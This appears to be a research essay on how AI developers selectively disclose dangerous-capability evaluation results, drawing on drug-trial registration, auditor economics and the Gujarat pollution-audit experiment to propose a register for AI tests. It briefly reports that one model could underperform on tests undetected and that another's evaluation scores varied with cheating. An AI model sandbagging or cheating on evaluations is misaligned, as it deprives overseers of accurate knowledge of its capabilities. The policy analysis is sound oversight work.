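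Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency, from training data to how people use the model. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall occurred because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But five companies assessed in both years also scored lower: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index also partly measures cooperation.

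The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. That fits the failed unravelling quite well.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rated 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the test properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. These averages exaggerate the gap, because the researchers searched for outside work by subject and so rarely included outsiders who had nothing to report, but gave developers a zero for any subject they left out. Developers' reporting declined over time,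 which is harder to attribute to the search method. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. Developers also largely stopped reporting environmental costs, though they had shown that they could.

The same researchers interviewed ten people involved in developing models. One said that companies run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews are few, and the study excluded dangerous capabilities, but people in the industry rarely describe the incentive so directly.

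*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the closest study on dangerous capabilities. The researchers checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist they had helped to write. Of its 23 criteria, eight were each fully met by at least one company, and another eight were each at least partly met by at least one. No company met the remaining seven, which include giving a full account of elicitation and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so reports from the rest of the industry were probably worse.

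Reed and colleagues also show how an omission can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, so a reader would think the new model was no better at laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the system card came out, so OpenAI probably wasn't trying to hide the improvement. But the card didn't warn readers that scores on the easier format might have reached their ceiling.

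Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took the virology test in a harder format. The card therefore showed readers a modest improvement over the previous model, but not that Gemini roughly matched or beat experts on all six tests.

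Outside evaluators also omit information from their reports. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by groups such as METR and UK AISI. Only seven specified what access, computing power or time the evaluators had. Only three gave any detail on how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people recruited for human comparison scores. Readers of the other 17 could not judge from the report how independent its evaluators were.

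### System cards in 2026

OpenAI now publishes system cards for models well outside its flagship line. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two voice models. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI issued an addendum to the GPT-5 card in November 2025. The addendum updated the safety figures and added tests for signs of psychosis, mania and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. An addendum is a sensible way to report on a modest update, and OpenAI could have published one for GPT-4.1.

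Developers also voluntarily disclose some unfavorable results in the larger cards of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform on tests undetected. Anthropic says it skipped human studies of Claude Opus 5's biology skills, so readers can see that the test was omitted. Reed and colleagues already thought in 2025 that reports were getting more detailed.

The systematic reviews mostly cover earlier reports, so they can't show the extent of this improvement. Reports still omit some details, including the length of OpenAI's testing period for GPT-5.6. The main problem at the leading companies is probably now incomplete reports rather than missing ones.

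### What reporting standards would force into the open

The STREAM checklist that Reed and colleagues used comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and was developed with 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which can accompany any kind of evaluation and focus on the circumstances in which evaluators worked.

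| Form of selective disclosure | What STREAM asks for | What an audit card asks for |
|---|---|---|
| No report, or a late one | Time allowed for interpreting results before release | Nothing directly |
| An omitted test | Nothing | The scope of the evaluation, but not a list of other tests |
| A result without its method | Model version, safeguards, elicitation, number of runs | Access, time, funding and computing power |
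| A favourable comparison | How the human experts were recruited and how they scored | Reasons for the chosen measures |
| An unsupported conclusion | Results that would rule danger in or out, and any disagreements | Assumptions, limitations and independent review |

Audit cards would also require evaluators to disclose who selected and paid them, which STREAM does not require. Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators state when a finding would expire, for instance after further training. This useful detail was missing from all 20 reports they examined.

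STREAM would have changed what readers learned from the o3 and Gemini reports, since it asks developers to give human scores and to flag any change to a test's usual method. Neither standard would reveal a test that the developer ran but left out, even if the developer filled in every field for the others. *Evaluation Cards (2026)*, a later proposal for combining published results in one format, acknowledges a similar weakness in its checks, which catch inaccurate entries but pass accurate ones that omit more important information. Readers could identify omitted tests only if developers listed their planned tests before running them, as drug companies now do with many clinical trials.

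Following the standards also takes time, and Staufer and colleagues worry that the work could overburden small evaluators. Much of the information needed for STREAM takes little work to report, though. For example, the number of questions and the experts' scores are often in the paper that introduced the test.

### Results that a developer has reason to keep secret

If testers find that a model can correct the mistakes that usually ruin one step in making a pathogen, publishing their prompts would help an attacker, and even naming the step might show them where to look. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. McCaslin and colleagues propose leaving the sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government institute,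 and printing that body's statement in the report.

This seems right, and it limits how much a developer can withhold for safety reasons. The developer could still publish the number of questions, the experts' average score, and whether the result crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already announce which danger level a model has reached, so they evidently don't consider that too dangerous to reveal. But the statement is only as reliable as the body that makes it, and a developer that chooses the body could choose a lenient one.

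Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the developer's commercial interest and its interest in looking safe are both reasons not to publish. A company may have a technique that gets much better performance from its model, and publishing it would help competitors. But the company could report how much the technique raised the score and let an outside expert check the rest in confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publication alone can never be enough, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

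Developers keep their training data secret. If a model was trained on material that resembles a safety test, its good behaviour on the test may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests. A company could publish the percentage of overlap without revealing the data, but it may have other reasons not to. Reuel and colleagues suspect that developers avoid some kinds of documentation because it might expose unlawful use of data.

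Unreleased models are the hardest case for disclosure, because developers usually write cards for launches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise by Anthropic to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports "when we deploy a model". Under such a promise, a company that abandons a model because of bad test results need not publish anything about it, although other developers could learn a lot from the failure. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and so was GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI shelved it.

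In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on models they use only inside the company, covering what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. This information would go in public system cards and in the confidential reports required by newer rules in California, New York and the European Union. Confidential reports make sense for details of internal research that competitors would want. The proposal covers models that staff are using, so a company that tested a model, found it dangerous and shut it down might have nothing to report.

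## What drug trials show about sponsors and unpublished results

Drug companies have the same reason as AI developers to publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. But a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must send its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including results it never publishes. Researchers have compared the FDA's files with medical journals and measured the difference. As a remedy, companies have also been required to declare their trials in advance, and there is some evidence of how well this works.

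### How often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

The main review of the question is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. Cochrane is a non-profit network that pools medical research. The reviewers collected 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

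Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate in quality and the evidence for the second as low. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

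Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. The reviewers found that sponsored studies did as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, hiding each assignment until the patient had enrolled, and keeping track of patients who dropped out. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

But these checks cover only part of what a sponsor controls. A company can compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the best existing drug, or with a rival drug at too low a dose. Either trial could be flawless by the usual standards. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports the reviewers' list of ways a sponsor can influence a study, from how it frames the question to "spin" in the conclusions. The checks also apply to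 one published study at a time, so they cannot detect unpublished studies.

Sponsors usually keep considerable control after a trial begins. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials from The Lancet. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them.

A more innocent explanation for some of the gap is that companies choose which drugs to test and may be good at picking ones that work. Comparing sponsored trials with independent ones can't rule this out, because they mostly test different things. Comparing two accounts of the same trial gives better evidence.

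### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues examined trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved. They obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients, partly through freedom-of-information requests. These files are a nearly complete record because a company has to tell the FDA in advance which trials it will rely on and exactly how it will analyse them, and later submit the raw data.

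The researchers then searched journals for each trial, matching on drug, dose, number of patients, trial length and lead investigator. If they found no match, they asked the company whether the trial had been published, sending a certified letter as a last resort.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive instead | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
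| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals made 94% of the trials look successful, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the FDA's data, but the journals made the benefit look about a third larger than it was.

The 11 recast trials are the most relevant to AI testing. Turner and colleagues compared each article with the plan the company had given the FDA. In all 11, the drug had failed on the primary outcome, the measurement the company had said would decide the trial. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better one. Each article could mislead even if its numbers were accurate, much as a developer can mislead by publishing its model's most reassuring score. Readers could not have noticed this without the original plan.

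The study does not show whether companies withheld the missing trials or journals rejected them. It also covers only one class of drug, but *Reporting bias in medical research* collects examples from 40 medical conditions.

### How trial registration works

Registration gives the public some of what the FDA already had. It has three stages.

Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor creates an entry on a public register, usually the American government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. The entry gives the treatment, the design, the planned number of patients, and the primary and secondary outcomes. Anyone can read it and see later changes. Leading medical journals have required advance registration for publication since 2005 (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*). American law has required registration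 of many trials since 2007.

After the trial, the sponsor generally has one year from the primary completion date to add the results to the same entry, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). The sponsor must report both good and bad results, even if the FDA never approves the drug. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) lists the contents, including the number of patients who took part at each stage, the results for every declared outcome, and the harms.

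If trial results are missing, the FDA can send a preliminary notice, then a formal notice, and then impose a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. It has rarely gone beyond the preliminary notice. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines.

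### What changed after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

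The likely explanation is that researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations for the drop. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so a switch to tougher comparison treatments doesn't explain it. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, so a decline in industry involvement doesn't explain it either. But the study can't separate the effect of registration from other changes in medicine around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for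 a new drug to help. Registration probably explains a good part of the drop, but the study doesn't show how much.

*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, found no such effect. In its sample, 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones reported a statistically significant primary outcome, a difference well within chance. One possible reason is that some researchers register late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that a fifth of the registered gastroenterology trials it sampled had been registered only retrospectively. Declaring a primary outcome that late proves little, because the researchers may already have seen some data.

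Reporting of antidepressant trials improved too. In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. They had exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much. New rules probably helped, and lawsuits and embarrassment over the first study may have too.

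Many trial results are still missing from the register. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had posted no results, and on 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Universities also report late, though they usually have less money at stake. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials and found that 58% had reported results anywhere within two years. Some results are therefore probably missing because of neglect, and a rule for AI developers would have to address delays by busy staff as well as deliberate concealment by companies.

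### A register for dangerous capability tests

An equivalent for AI could work like this:

1. Before testing a model, the developer lists every test it will use to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. For each test it states the elicitation plan (tools, number of attempts, computing budget, any further training), the scoring rules, and the score at which it will act.
2. It lodges the plan with an outside body, which records the date. The developer also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.
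3. It sends the outside body the results of every listed test, including tests it abandoned and models it decided not to release.
4. It reports any change of plan and the reason. It may add tests or try harder, but it may not drop a test or raise the threshold after seeing a score.
5. Before release, the outside body publishes a statement of whether the developer ran everything it listed, what it changed, and whether any score reached the threshold. If the developer shelves the model, the statement is due by a fixed date.

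In the earlier invented example, a team stopped at 47%, below its 50% threshold, although its last round of work had added nine points. If its plan had required work to continue until two rounds in a row added less than two points each, the team would have had to go on and would have reached 56%. Step 3 would also catch omitted tests.

The main weakness of this scheme is that a developer could register a weak plan for a dangerous capability test and follow it exactly. A drug company wants to find an effect, and a careless trial tends to hide one, so the company has a reason to test well even if nobody checks its plan. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentive. An expert therefore has to criticise the plan before testing starts, as METR criticised OpenAI's method for gpt-oss, and the plan should set a minimum effort that the developer can exceed.

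A pilot study suggests that preregistration is manageable despite the objection that models change too fast. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a developer may produce a new checkpoint every week. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is about p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired answer. The researchers first tried their protocol on 14 existing models. On 25 March they registered the datasets, 11 model configurations, the rules for excluding data and the thresholds. They then applied the protocol to six models released later, and named the first eligible one, Grok 4.20, as the main test.

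A test plan can be written for the next model, whatever it turns out to be, and the developer can rerun it on each new checkpoint. Researchers who registered plans for later models could not have seen the results first, because those models did not exist yet. But a developer can test early checkpoints privately before it writes its plan, so it would have to register before training the model, or at least disclose the scores it had already seen.

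Evaluators also improvise when they probe a model by hand, following up whatever looks odd. Nobody can write those steps down in advance, so requiring a plan for all such work would probably make testing worse. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) argues against preregistering NLP research in general, partly because other researchers can correct mistakes quickly and easily, but favours it where the risk is high. Similarly, it seems sensible for developers to register the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and to explore without a plan otherwise, provided they report anything alarming they find.

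Finally, publishing a test can ruin it, because if the questions get into a model's training data, a later score may reflect memory. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private for this reason. Drug trials have no real equivalent, since publishing a protocol does not change how a patient's body responds to the drug. The AI plan would therefore go to an outside body, which the public would have to trust, and only the hash and the final statement would be made public.

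Parts of this scheme already exist. OpenAI set its gpt-oss thresholds in advance, so filing them with an outsider would have taken little extra work. In the STREAM checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether developers registered in advance the results that would overturn their conclusion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register research plans with a verification authority, and suggests automating the process because reviews of medical research are slow. The proposed system is meant to catch forbidden research, but it could also hold test plans. No frontier developer is publicly known to file all its plans and results with an outsider.

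Companies had to submit their antidepressant trial results to the FDA to get a drug approved, so the agency's private files were nearly complete. The public register has large gaps because companies can usually leave results out without paying a penalty. A register of AI tests would probably fill up only if developers had to submit their results before they could release a model.

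## The economics of auditors and inspections

A drug company that keeps an embarrassing trial's results off the public register risks little, because the FDA rarely goes beyond a warning. Economists can say fairly precisely when such a company will obey a rule and when the people who check on it will report what they find. A large experiment in India tested some of their answers.

### When it pays to break a rule

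The basic condition goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that an authority catches and punishes the company, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from cutting corners.

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $50 million by skipping some promised tests and releasing its model a month early. If a regulator catches one in five violations and fines the company $100 million, the expected penalty is only $20 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. The regulator could remove this incentive by raising the fine above $250 million or catching more than half of the violations.

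Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million on its contract with Southwest if the FAA required simulator training for the 737 MAX. In 2021 it agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million to settle a charge that it had conspired to mislead the agency. A company facing only that penalty would have had a financial reason to be honest if it thought the chance of punishment was above 82%. The whole settlement, including compensation for airlines and victims' families, came to about $2.5 billion, which lowers that threshold to about 8%.

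Some violations are so profitable that no realistic fine would deter them. If a developer could gain $20 billion by breaking the rules to release a new model first, and the regulator caught one violation in five, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, and it is hard to imagine a court ordering it.

If the authority also takes away the gain, the condition becomes p × (F + G) > G. In this example the fine would still have to exceed $80 billion, because the developer would keep its gain four times out of five. But if the authority caught nine violations in ten, a fine of about $2.2 billion would be enough. An authority that checks products before sale can get closer to that rate, and the company earns nothing from a product until the check is over. American regulators got Volkswagen to admit to its defeat device by threatening to withhold certificates for the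 next year's cars.

The formula leaves out a good deal. Many staff would refuse to skip a safety test whatever it cost the company, while a manager whose bonus depends on the launch may take risks that shareholders would not. Still, the formula suggests starting with detection in frontier AI. Outsiders rarely learn that a developer skipped a test, so p is probably low, and giving someone the access to find out is likely to be easier than raising fines to tens of billions of dollars.

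### Finding a fault and reporting it

The chance of detection depends on the people who do the checking. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. (The other, from 2014, equates audit quality with how much assurance the audit gives that the accounts are good.) In symbols:

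audit quality = P(finds the fault) × P(reports it, having found it)

An auditor who finds 80% of faults and reports half of those has a quality of 40%. Even if better training enabled the auditor to find every fault, they would still report only half.

DeAngelo also explained how future fees can lower the second number. An auditor spends a lot of time in the first year learning a client's books. After that, the same auditor can do the work more cheaply than any newcomer, and so can charge more than the work costs. The auditor loses this profit if the client leaves. In a simple version of the choice, keeping quiet pays if

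d × V > s × L

where d is the chance that the client leaves over a bad report, V is the future profit from that client, s is the chance that someone later exposes the auditor's silence, and L is what the auditor would then lose.

Suppose an auditor finds a fault at a client worth $3 million in future profit. If the client has a 50% chance of leaving after an honest report, reporting costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If silence carries a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million, silence costs only $0.5 million on average. A much larger firm might have $100 million of other business at stake, so silence would cost it $5 million on average and it would report the fault. This is why DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more honest.

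For an AI evaluator that accepts no fees, such as METR, continued access to new models plays much the same role as V. Working closely with a developer can also make an evaluator more likely to find faults but less likely to report them. As an invented example, an evaluator who can only send prompts might find 30% of a model's dangerous faults and report 95% of those, for a quality of about 29%. An embedded evaluator with better access might find 70% but report only half of them, after months of working alongside the developer's staff and hoping for a renewed contract. Its quality would be 35%, which is still slightly better. If it reported only 40% of the faults it found, the outside evaluator would be more useful. Nobody has measured the real rates.

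### Certifiers chosen by the companies they certify

A certifier examines a product and vouches for it to buyers. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) that, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors can make the most money by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

Suppose a market's products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and each seller knows its product's worth but buyers do not. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is $25. Sellers whose products are worth more than $50 pay it, and the rest sell uncertified. Buyers then pay $25 for an uncertified product, which is the average worth of that group. The certifier's revenue averages $12.50 per seller in the market.

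Now suppose the certifier certifies only that a product meets a minimal standard, which almost every product does. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, every seller needs a certificate. A certified product sells for $50, the overall average, so the certifier can charge every seller almost $50. It earns nearly four times as much and tells buyers almost nothing. Buyers' suspicion of silence should make companies publish their own results, but here it makes money for the certifier.

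A developer often doesn't know how dangerous its model is until it runs the tests. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) analyses sellers in the same position, who choose both the test and what to disclose. It concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard. *Coarse Grades* gives everyday examples of pass/fail labels. Underwriters Laboratory, which tests the safety of electrical goods, gives products a pass/fail label and usually keeps the exact results confidential. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets an energy-efficiency standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the actual figures.

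Developers' system cards contain a lot of detail, but their most important statement, whether a model reached a threshold, is still a pass or a fail. OpenAI also kept some of its gpt-oss thresholds secret.

Lizzeri's result is weaker if sellers can improve their products. If nearly every seller gets a certificate, none of them has a reason to spend money on quality. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) explains that a certifier then has to reveal some information to give sellers that reason. This matters for AI because one purpose of outside testing is to make developers invest in safety.

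Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification can inform a market better when sellers pay for it than when buyers do. If a seller could have bought a certificate but didn't, buyers can infer that it probably has something to hide. If only buyers can order the test, they learn nothing about quality from a missing certificate. The argument holds if buyers notice missing certificates, but users of AI models seem to take little notice of missing safety reports.

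Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But competition can do harm if sellers can shop around in private. Suppose five evaluators are all honest and competent, but each has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that consults all five and publishes only the best report has a 67% chance of having a clean report to publish. The problem gets worse if evaluators are less honest, because a reputation for leniency attracts clients. A simple defence is to make developers name every evaluator they approached and publish what each one concluded.

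### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on shopping for auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which for most of them was well below the cost of the measurements. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

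The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A common pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
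| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same. Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were under the ordinary system, without warning their auditors.

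Auditors must have invented many of the figures in the ordinary reports. For airborne particles, they put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, while the colleges' re-checks found 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, and the colleges found 59%. If plants had really kept their emissions just under the limit, the re-checks would have shown the same pattern.

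Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The reforms cut this false compliance by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution in the plants they had been assigned than in the plants that had hired them. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing rules for evaluators, because the difference came from the firms' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

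The researchers also measured emissions six months after the last audits, and average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than in the ordinary group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually spread). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group influenced the estimate. It drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

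Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The deterrence condition explains this well. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it took one of these steps in more than 70% of cases. Honest audits raised p for every plant, but F was large only for the worst offenders, so the others had little reason to cut pollution.

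The experiment cannot show which reform caused the effect, because each plant in the reformed group got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Some parts probably would not have worked alone. An auditor with higher pay and no re-checks could have taken the extra money without auditing more accurately. Re-checks without random assignment would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants would still have hired them. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have been tempted to skip them.

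Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But every auditor in the group moved to the new pay scale at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also reported more accurately on plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they realised that a re-check could happen there too.

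Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they say these figures are far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors if the scheme had run longer. Each year, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit, and the dirtiest plants under the ordinary system seem to have been among the most likely to avoid one. An AI evaluation scheme that developers can opt out of may have the same problem.

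### Credit ratings and factory inspections

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used this delay to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's was charging issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds for which it could expect higher fees or whose issuers were weaker.

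Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. One found that ratings of the same company by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The other compared how two teams within one agency judged complex bundles of debt. The surveillance team was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and disagreement between them predicted later downgrades. None of these studies was a randomised experiment, but together they make it hard to believe that payment by the issuer has no effect on ratings.

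Clothing brands send auditors to check hours, wages and safety at their suppliers' factories. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Payment might not explain the whole difference, because better factories may be more willing to pay for their own audits. Repeat auditors may also record fewer violations because the factory has fixed its problems between visits. Better-trained and more experienced teams found more violations, so the auditors' skill also affected the results.

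Garment brands also pool money for safety. Under the International Accord, which grew out of the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, brands pay fees on a sliding scale to fund its safety programmes. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest similar fees for AI companies, but note that the Accord depends on brands choosing to join.

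### Why AI evaluators are harder to check

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that upsets one could lose a large part of its work and be unable to replace it. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study. Random assignment would do less good if only two or three groups could test how much a model helps with biological weapons, and all of them had worked with the developer before.

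Evaluators also have some power because there are few of them. A developer that dropped METR would struggle to find a substitute, and journalists would ask why it had dropped METR. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, but they point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States haven't kept reporting reliable without oversight.

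Reputation also works slowly if mistakes take a long time to show. A re-check could expose an invented pollution reading in Gujarat within days. An evaluator who keeps quiet about a model's ability to help with an attack may be exposed only when someone carries one out, perhaps years later, and even then it may be unclear whether the model made the difference. In the formula for the auditor's choice, s is therefore small, so the evaluator's expected loss from keeping quiet is small even if L is enormous.

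The re-check is the hardest part of the Gujarat design to copy. The colleges could compare their readings with the auditors' because both used the same methods to measure the same thing. Ziosi and colleagues say frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technological change. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating, so a regulator that wanted to pay evaluators for accuracy would first have to decide which estimate was accurate. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay evaluators for following an approved plan, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. That removes the worst incentives, but an evaluator could still earn the full fee by perfectly following a mediocre plan.

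A cruder re-check is possible for dangerous capabilities, because most errors there make the model look weaker than it is. If a second team gets the same model to do something the first team said it couldn't, without cheating and on a similar budget, the first result was too low. A regulator could order re-checks for a random fifth of tests, as in Gujarat. This would be expensive and would miss any capability that both teams failed to elicit.

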